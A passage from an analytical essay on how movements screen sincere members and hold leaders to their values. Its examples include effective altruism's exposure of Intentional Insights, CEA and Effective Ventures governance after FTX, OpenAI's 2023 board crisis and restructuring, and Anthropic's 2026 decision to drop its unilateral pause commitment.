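The 135 sincere applicants who are rejected may not be a random selection either. Suppose 90 of the 900 sincere applicants disagree with the movement's usual views, and the screen rejects half of them but only a ninth of the others. The total is still 135, but dissenters fall from 10% of the sincere applicants to about 6% of the sincere people admitted. Opportunists don't mind giving answers they don't believe, so a test of opinions is hardest on honest people who disagree. *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, a critique of effective altruism, argues that members already apply such a test when they call someone "value-aligned". According to the critique, the phrase in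 practice means accepting a package of views that includes longtermism and utilitarianism, although it sounds like agreement about doing good.

An applicant's employer is also a poor test of shared values. Someone who joined a respected AI safety institute for the salary has the same line on their CV as a colleague who joined out of fear for humanity, and someone who shares that fear but criticizes the institute probably never worked there.

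A record of past sacrifice is harder to fake than a promise. Giving What We Can's 10% pledge lasts for the rest of a person's working life, but signing it is free, so a history of donations is more useful evidence. Most pledgers stop recording their donations after some years. Even expecting real donations won't deter an opportunist if the reward is large enough. For example, an applicant who could earn $80,000 at an effective altruist charity and $65,000 elsewhere could give away $8,000 a year to seem committed and still be $7,000 better off before tax.

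Asking for a percentage of income is fairer than asking for a fixed sum, but giving a tenth is still harder for someone earning $30,000, who may need the money for heating, than for someone earning $300,000, who may only have to skip a holiday. Students have little income to give from, and a parent with two jobs can't offer a record of volunteering instead. A recruiter who looks for past sacrifice could allow for this by asking what people gave up relative to what they had, but this requires private information about their finances and families that many sincere people would reasonably refuse to give.

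### The slow exposure of Intentional Insights

Gleb Tsipursky had taken the pledge. He and his wife founded Intentional Insights in 2014 to promote rational thinking to a wide audience, and from late 2015 he wrote frequently on the EA Forum. *Concerns with Intentional Insights* (Kaufman, Lewis and colleagues, October 2016) documented a long list of misleading practices. People he paid had praised his posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong as if they were strangers to him, and he had thanked them without mentioning that they worked for him. He also described himself as a best-selling author because his self-help book, which sold 50 copies in its first two weeks, had briefly topped a small category on Amazon.

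He also claimed support he didn't have. In May 2016 the director of Giving What We Can asked him to stop claiming its support, but in October his website still listed it as an active collaborator. One of his documents suggested that his articles for another charity, The Life You Can Save, each reached over 5,000 people, at least 12% of whom donated, which would be more than 600 donations per article. The charity estimated that all of the articles together brought in about 3,000 visitors and two or three donations.

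Anyone considering a grant could have learned much of this by asking the organisations he named. Such a check is harder to prepare for than a test of opinions, because someone else gives the answer. But it depends on that person being honest and well informed, and Tsipursky's donation figures came from a reference letter by a former employee of The Life You Can Save.

Individual readers had caught him several times. A LessWrong user pointed out that the praise from his staff was misleading. Another time, he denied asking supporters to vote for his posts, and six hours later somebody produced a screenshot of him doing it. But each time he thanked his critics and said he had "updated", which is what effective altruists hope to hear. One commenter observed that experienced critics, who had stopped believing him, looked harsh to newcomers, who saw him as polite and willing to learn.

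The wider community reacted only after Jeff Kaufman, a blogger and donor, publicly criticised Tsipursky in August 2016, more than nine months after Tsipursky's first post on the EA Forum. Kaufman recalls in *Details Behind the InIn Document* (2016) that over 500 comments followed. Volunteers then compiled the evidence into a document, which took two months and about 2,000 edits, partly because they were perfectionists working in their spare time. They sent Tsipursky drafts and corrected some unfair accusations, including one that he had directly bought fake "likes". They couldn't agree on what the community should do about him.

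Some readers thought this care was excessive and had given Tsipursky more time. Others thought a fair, thorough investigation would encourage honesty in future. It is unclear whether he was an opportunist. One commenter pointed out that he had worked hard for little apparent profit, and thought he might be bad at judging how to behave. A screen for sincerity would not have stopped someone who believed in the cause but promoted it dishonestly.

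### Who can exclude someone from a movement

Two days after the document appeared, MacAskill (2016) announced in *Setting Community Norms and Values* that CEA was cutting all ties with Intentional Insights and would not let the group speak at CEA conferences. CEA's staff had discussed suspending Tsipursky from the EA Forum for three months. MacAskill thought Tsipursky's conduct easily warranted the suspension, but that neither CEA, which helped run the forum, nor anyone else had the legitimacy to impose it. He proposed a written set of principles and a panel to judge serious violations.

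In the longest reply, a reader argued against a panel. Dishonest people, the reader wrote, would look for loopholes in any written rules. Most offenders were probably incompetent rather than malicious, and many had presumably stopped after someone spoke to them privately. If a panel publicly shamed one of them unfairly, their friends might leave as well. Another reader answered that dishonest people can also manipulate an informal process, and that professional associations discipline their members without breaking up.

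CEA published its principles the following year but scaled back the plan for a panel, partly to avoid giving one group too much influence. A disappointed commenter on *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles* wrote that community action was "all that we're back to having now".

CEA's community health team excludes people mostly for how they treat others. In 2022 CEA described all 19 cases of this kind that the team had handled in about a year. The team kept two people out of conferences, one of them for deliberately endangering another member and sending threats. In several cases it took no action. Only a few cases involved dishonesty. In one, a scheduled speaker appeared to have exaggerated their achievements. The team would probably never hear about an opportunist who was pleasant to everyone.

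The team often has to decide without hearing both sides. Its account, by Julia Wise, describes "Steve", a composite of several real people, whose ex-partner and former local group complained that he had intimidated or pressured them. None of the complainants wanted to be identified, so the team banned him from conferences without being able to tell him why, and he couldn't answer the complaints. Wise admitted that such decisions will sometimes be wrong. But if the team didn't keep complaints confidential, people who fear retaliation would stop reporting problems. Since August 2024, the *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) has allowed exceptions to confidentiality where the law requires them or there is a risk of serious danger.

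The same team sometimes advises grantmakers. In one case, a funder had heard vague reports of misconduct by someone in its field. The team traced the complaint and found that it was less serious than it had sounded. Checks can therefore catch dishonest people and also protect others from exaggerated rumours. But Wise warned members not to assume that anyone had thoroughly vetted the people they met at events.

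LessWrong's moderators have an easier task, because they can judge what people write without deciding whether to trust the writers. They review a newcomer's first post or comment, and the site limits how often people can post if readers keep voting them down. Having a post rejected harms someone much less than being secretly banned from conferences. The danger is more that strict moderation will drive away newcomers who would have become good contributors, as seems to have happened at Wikipedia.

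### Choosing people or changing them

Screening can only choose among applicants, whereas training may change them. Suppose that of the 900 sincere applicants in the first example, 600 hold the movement's values and 300 are lukewarm. The screen wrongly rejects 135 of them, 60 committed and 75 lukewarm. Suppose also that a year of training wins over 40% of the lukewarm people who receive it and none of the insincere.

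| Policy | Committed | Lukewarm | Insincere | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone, no training | 600 | 300 | 100 | 60% |
| Screen, no training | 540 | 225 | 30 | 68% |
| Admit everyone and train them | 720 | 180 | 100 | 72% |
| Screen and train | 630 | 135 | 30 | 79% |

Combining screening with training produces the highest share of committed members. But compared with training everyone, it keeps out 70 insincere members and loses 90 committed ones. That loss is worth accepting if the programme leads straight to jobs with large budgets, but not in a discussion group, where an insincere member can only waste people's time.

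The table is based on the assumptions that everyone gets equally good training and that training works. Equally good training is easier to provide in a reading group than at MATS, where about 100 mentors take about 120 people. A programme with more suitable applicants than places could test whether training works by choosing among them by lottery, then asking both winners and losers about their values several years later. Some of the losers will have learned the same ideas elsewhere, which would make the programme's effect look smaller than it is, but comparing graduates only with people whom staff rejected would make it look larger.

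## Rules meant to hold leaders to a movement's values

A movement that chooses its members well can still change direction if its leaders do. Founders try to prevent this with written principles, independent boards, conflict-of-interest rules, whistleblower protections, member votes, and legal structures that put a mission above profit. These measures work only if someone outside the leadership can notice a breach and bear the consequences of stopping it.

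### The iron law and an exception

The sociologist Robert Michels doubted that anyone could hold leaders to a movement's values. His *Political Parties* (1911) drew mainly on the German Social Democrats, who demanded democracy for their country while a small group of officials ran their party. Michels thought the same would happen in any large organisation, and called this the "iron law of oligarchy". He argued that a large party needs full-time officials, who soon know more than the members about how it works and control its newspapers and money. Most members are busy and grateful that someone else does the work. An official who loses office may have to go back to the factory, so officials grow cautious and protect the organisation, and their own positions in it, at the expense of its aims.

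The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union that Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). The union had two permanent parties, and its members repeatedly voted sitting leaders out. This had less to do with the union's rules than with the printers' lives. Printers earned nearly as much as their officials, so a defeated leader could return to printing without much hardship. They also worked odd hours and socialised together in clubs the leaders didn't control, where an opposition could organise.

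Elections keep leaders close to the members, though not necessarily to the founders' values. If enough newcomers don't share a founding value, the members who do become a minority and lose any vote that divides the membership over it. A board that picks its own successors is less exposed to newcomers' influence, but members can't remove it if it drifts from the founding values.

### Who can overrule CEA

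Effective altruists don't elect the leaders of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity, legally housed CEA and about a dozen other projects. Its boards chose Zach Robinson as CEA's chief executive on the advice of a three-person search committee, according to Effective Ventures' *Zach Robinson will be CEA's next CEO*. One committee member, Claire Zabel, was a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), CEA's main funder.

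Robinson's commitment to put principles before any single cause is a written rule of the weakest kind. Robinson and his chief of staff later reported that the boards had been open to other directions when they were looking for a chief executive, so the next chief executive could presumably drop the commitment with little more than an awkward announcement. A breach would also be hard to prove. Robinson reported in his 2024 announcement that a third of the main-stage content at the 2023 EA Global conferences covered no particular cause. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and 15% about animals. Existential risk therefore took up about 43% of all main-stage content. That could be a fair result of applying the principles, or a sign that the organisers had already decided which cause to favour.

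Robinson said CEA emphasised existential risk because its staff and many experienced effective altruists thought it especially important, and because he didn't think CEA should simply copy the average opinion in the community. But he also recognised that deferring to experienced people could become circular. If the leaders in a survey favour existential risk, organisers may invite more people who work on it to the next meeting of leaders, and support for it will be even higher in the next survey.

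Robinson also said that most of CEA's funding came from an Open Philanthropy team concerned mainly with risks from new technology, and he thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. The funder could therefore influence what CEA did without breaking or rewriting any principle. Robinson wanted more varied funding, and this was part of the reason CEA merged in 2025 with EA Funds, which raises money from other donors.

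Ozzie Gooen, a long-standing effective altruist, thinks Open Philanthropy has great power over the movement but tries to avoid responsibility for it, which leaves a leadership vacuum. Many members assume that the funder is partly accountable to them, but he thinks the funder sees a series of grants that each have to be worth the money. Someone replying from the funder's side said that accountability was difficult in both directions. A funder can withdraw money afterwards, though this hurts its reputation, but it couldn't have stopped Sam Bankman-Fried from appearing on podcasts. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a harsher complaint, that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. If so, many of the people best placed to criticise a funder also hope to receive a grant from it.

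In his 2024 announcement, Robinson described the community as CEA's "team, not its customers", because CEA exists to improve the world rather than satisfy members. Some readers objected that CEA's influence depends on people accepting it as the organiser of shared events and forums, so those people should have a say in how it behaves. Others answered that anyone who dislikes the conferences can organise their own. That is true, but a rival organiser would need a funder and have to persuade people to fly to a second conference.

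The commitment to principles has also left CEA's managers free to make large changes. A departing team leader wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that their team had expected to build a community on the forum but had shifted to growth instead. The leader was proud of meeting the targets but had mixed feelings about the change. Both aims fit the four principles, so the principles gave no basis for choosing between them.

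CEA can't give orders to other organisations either. In September 2026 the funding platform Manifund announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm and gone to prison for her part in the FTX fraud. She had already worked there for two months under a pseudonym. In Chen and Carol (2026), *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*, Austin Chen argued that she had admitted her faults, served her sentence and deserved a chance to contribute. Robinson also believed in second chances, but thought she had not yet earned a role with influence over charitable money. He wrote that "nobody runs EA, including CEA", and that CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events. Manifund could still keep Ellison.

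### Effective Ventures after FTX

One trustee of Effective Ventures was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to it. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, reported in *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that the British charity had not required new trustees to disclose potential conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed. The Commission found no evidence that any conflict had gone unmanaged or that a trustee had acted against the charity's interests. It also found that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse.

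Robinson, who ran the American half of Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed, was more critical in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. Effective Ventures' two charities had projects with a combined budget of over $100 million, but neither charity had a chief executive, and in mid-2022 they shared one in-house lawyer. Some projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid.

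Every member of both boards was new by the time Robinson wrote. The reforms required directors to declare conflicts whenever they voted, and directors often withdrew from decisions even when the rules didn't require it. Staff could complain anonymously to the boards, and the charities checked the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson admitted that these checks would probably not have uncovered the fraud at FTX, because that would have taken expert auditors with access to the company's accounts.

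Becca Kagan, who had resigned from the board in protest, thought the main failure was some leaders' conduct. In a statement quoted in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership...*, she wrote that they had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and shown no interest in reform after the fraud came out. A commenter on Kagan's post *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* replied that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, and that nobody would trust a bank whose main safeguard was executives hearing gossip. But leaders didn't need proof of fraud to stop praising a donor whose former colleagues had complained about him.

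Effective Ventures paid for an outside investigation by the law firm Mintz, whose lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known of the fraud. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. Robinson published only the conclusion, because witnesses had spoken in confidence and publishing more could have weakened the charities' legal position. These are good reasons, but people who already distrusted the leadership had to take its word, or its lawyers' word, for the result. Robinson opposed a further inquiry because he thought witnesses would talk only if the investigator kept the details private.

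The last reform was to break up Effective Ventures, so that one project's lawsuit or scandal couldn't bankrupt the others. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours (2025) have become independent, and CEA was the only project left by early 2026. The British charity expects to close, according to its accounts (EV UK, 2025).

So the reformed rules bind organisations that are disappearing, and each new board can keep or rewrite them. The new boards aren't entirely separate from each other. *80,000 Hours has completed its spin-out and has new boards* lists directors who worked at CEA and Open Philanthropy. Robinson had described the underlying problem, which is that people who understand the movement well enough to govern its organisations tend to have friends and jobs in it. An outsider would have fewer conflicts, but might not notice when an organisation was abandoning its values.

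### A test of the complaint procedures

*CEA's response to sexual harassment*, by Frances, a former member of CEA's events team, describes how its procedures failed her. In November 2024 a colleague sent the human resources staff, Robinson and others a document that included a sexualised account of her rape, which was unrelated to her work. Staff were supposed to report harassment to several of the people who received it. None of them acted on it. CEA began to investigate only when Frances herself complained nine months later.

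Outside lawyers concluded that the document was harassment, but CEA's managers expected her to work in the same office as the colleague who wrote it. She resigned and appealed to the board. A second outside investigator found that the document was sexual harassment and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The colleague then left, Robinson apologised, and CEA reached a settlement that left her free to write about what had happened.

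Robinson said that staff had treated the document as a confidential complaint by its author about a colleague, and had failed to see that its contents were harmful. He accepted that CEA should have investigated without waiting for Frances. CEA had already rewritten its anti-harassment policy after an earlier case, so she doubted that more policies were the answer. Appealing outside management worked better than the first procedure, but only after she had given up her job. She had also told the board that she planned to publish her account, and she can't know how much that affected the outcome.

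### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

The two companies close to the AI risk movement have far more at stake than any charity. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, its leaders wrote that their primary duty was to humanity, and promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that shared their values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before they did. In 2019 they created a company to raise money from investors, capped the investors' profits, and left the nonprofit's board in control.

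Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce that purpose, so in 2023 Anthropic's leaders added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and gradually gain the right to choose a majority of its directors. Robinson was one of the first five trustees. The same year, Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safety measures in place.

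| Rule | Who could change it | Main cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI's directors | Bad publicity |
| The nonprofit's control of OpenAI | OpenAI's directors, unless the attorneys general of California or Delaware objected | Long negotiations and possible lawsuits |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic's directors, after consulting the trust | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic's trust | A large enough majority of shareholders, even without the trustees' consent | Persuading that many shareholders |

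Bad publicity deters a small company better than a large one. Suppose a promise costs $10 million a year to keep, and breaking it would cost $50 million in lost staff and customers, so the managers keep it. If the company grows until keeping the promise costs $1 billion and breaking it costs $500 million, the same managers may break it without having changed their values.

### OpenAI's board uses its power

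On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him and owed nothing to investors. But within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

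The employees may not have been putting money ahead of the mission. The directors had given almost no explanation for firing Altman, so employees could sincerely have thought them reckless. Lawyers hired by the new board concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from a concern about safety, though OpenAI published only a summary of their findings. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, including about the company's safety processes. Whatever the motives on each side, the nonprofit's legal control was of little use when nearly everyone who could do the work was ready to go elsewhere.

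In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. This demand made it harder for staff to warn the public, and OpenAI's leaders dropped it after the report.

In December 2024, OpenAI's leaders proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Former employees and others objected, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got involved, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The restructuring, completed that October, removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit held about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth roughly $130 billion, and kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and a committee of the nonprofit can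 halt the release of a model.

Supporters can fairly call this an adaptation to new circumstances. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected to need substantial resources, and few people then knew how many billions of dollars advanced models would cost. The nonprofit also became one of the richest charities in the world. But nearly the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, so they would have to restrain themselves. The attorneys general did more than the charter to preserve the nonprofit's control, probably because they could go to court and didn't own shares.

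OpenAI's charter still promises to help a rival that is careful enough and close enough to building AGI, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether a rival qualifies. The company is still competing with Anthropic and Google.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its 2023 policy and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Its leaders argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. The company promised instead to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

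This argument could well be right. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by Anthropic's models from 2% to 1%, while the loss of a careful competitor would raise the chance of one caused by other companies. The pause would still be worthwhile if that second chance rose from 10% to 10.5%, but it would do harm if the chance rose to 12%. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the company estimating them would lose money by pausing.

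Anthropic also already had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise, and a promise to pause matters most when others won't. By 2026 the competition was faster, and governments had not passed the binding rules that many people had hoped for. Those changes were a reason to reconsider, but the promise was still a weak guarantee, because the directors could withdraw it at about the time when keeping it might have begun to hurt the company. There is no publicly known case of the trustees overruling the directors.

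In November 2026, when Anthropic was about to go public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signers were safety researchers and others wanted AI to advance faster, so they can't all have wanted the same thing from Anthropic.

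The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the main defence of Anthropic in late 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to work there. He thought the world would be worse off without the company, because a leading developer can show what good safety practice looks like, share credible evidence of danger, and support regulation. He thought these benefits outweighed its contribution to the AI race, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He didn't see working there as endorsing everything the company did. He thought he was considerably more worried than the typical Anthropic employee or leader about AI systems escaping human control, and he might have pushed harder for regulation than the company did.

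Carlsmith's argument depends on Anthropic continuing to behave better than its rivals, which outsiders can check. It doesn't depend on the promise to pause, so the February decision doesn't refute it. He also described how the job might distort his judgement, for example through owning shares or spending his days with people who agree with the company. Anthropic had agreed that he could publish freely on anything except his work there, and he wrote that he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write publicly as he wanted. Announcing such a condition in advance makes it more embarrassing to ignore.

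### Pressure from employees

Because a company can't build models without its employees, OpenAI's staff were able to overturn a decision within a week in 2023. They have more power over their leaders than effective altruists have over CEA. But an AI researcher who forces a company to slow down may lose a fortune in shares, whereas Lipset's printers could vote against their union's leaders without losing much.

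The July 2026 letter, which asked the US government to help prepare for a coordinated slowdown, was an easier way to apply pressure. It also fits Anthropic's stated reason for changing its policy, since a company that won't pause alone because its rivals would race ahead should want a way for everyone to slow down together.

But the letter's signers didn't say what they would do if their employers refused to slow down when the time came. In 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to resign unless the board met their demand. If the safety researchers at one company made a similar threat about a specific danger, before anyone knew whether it would arise, directors would find it harder to set aside than a policy they can rewrite themselves.
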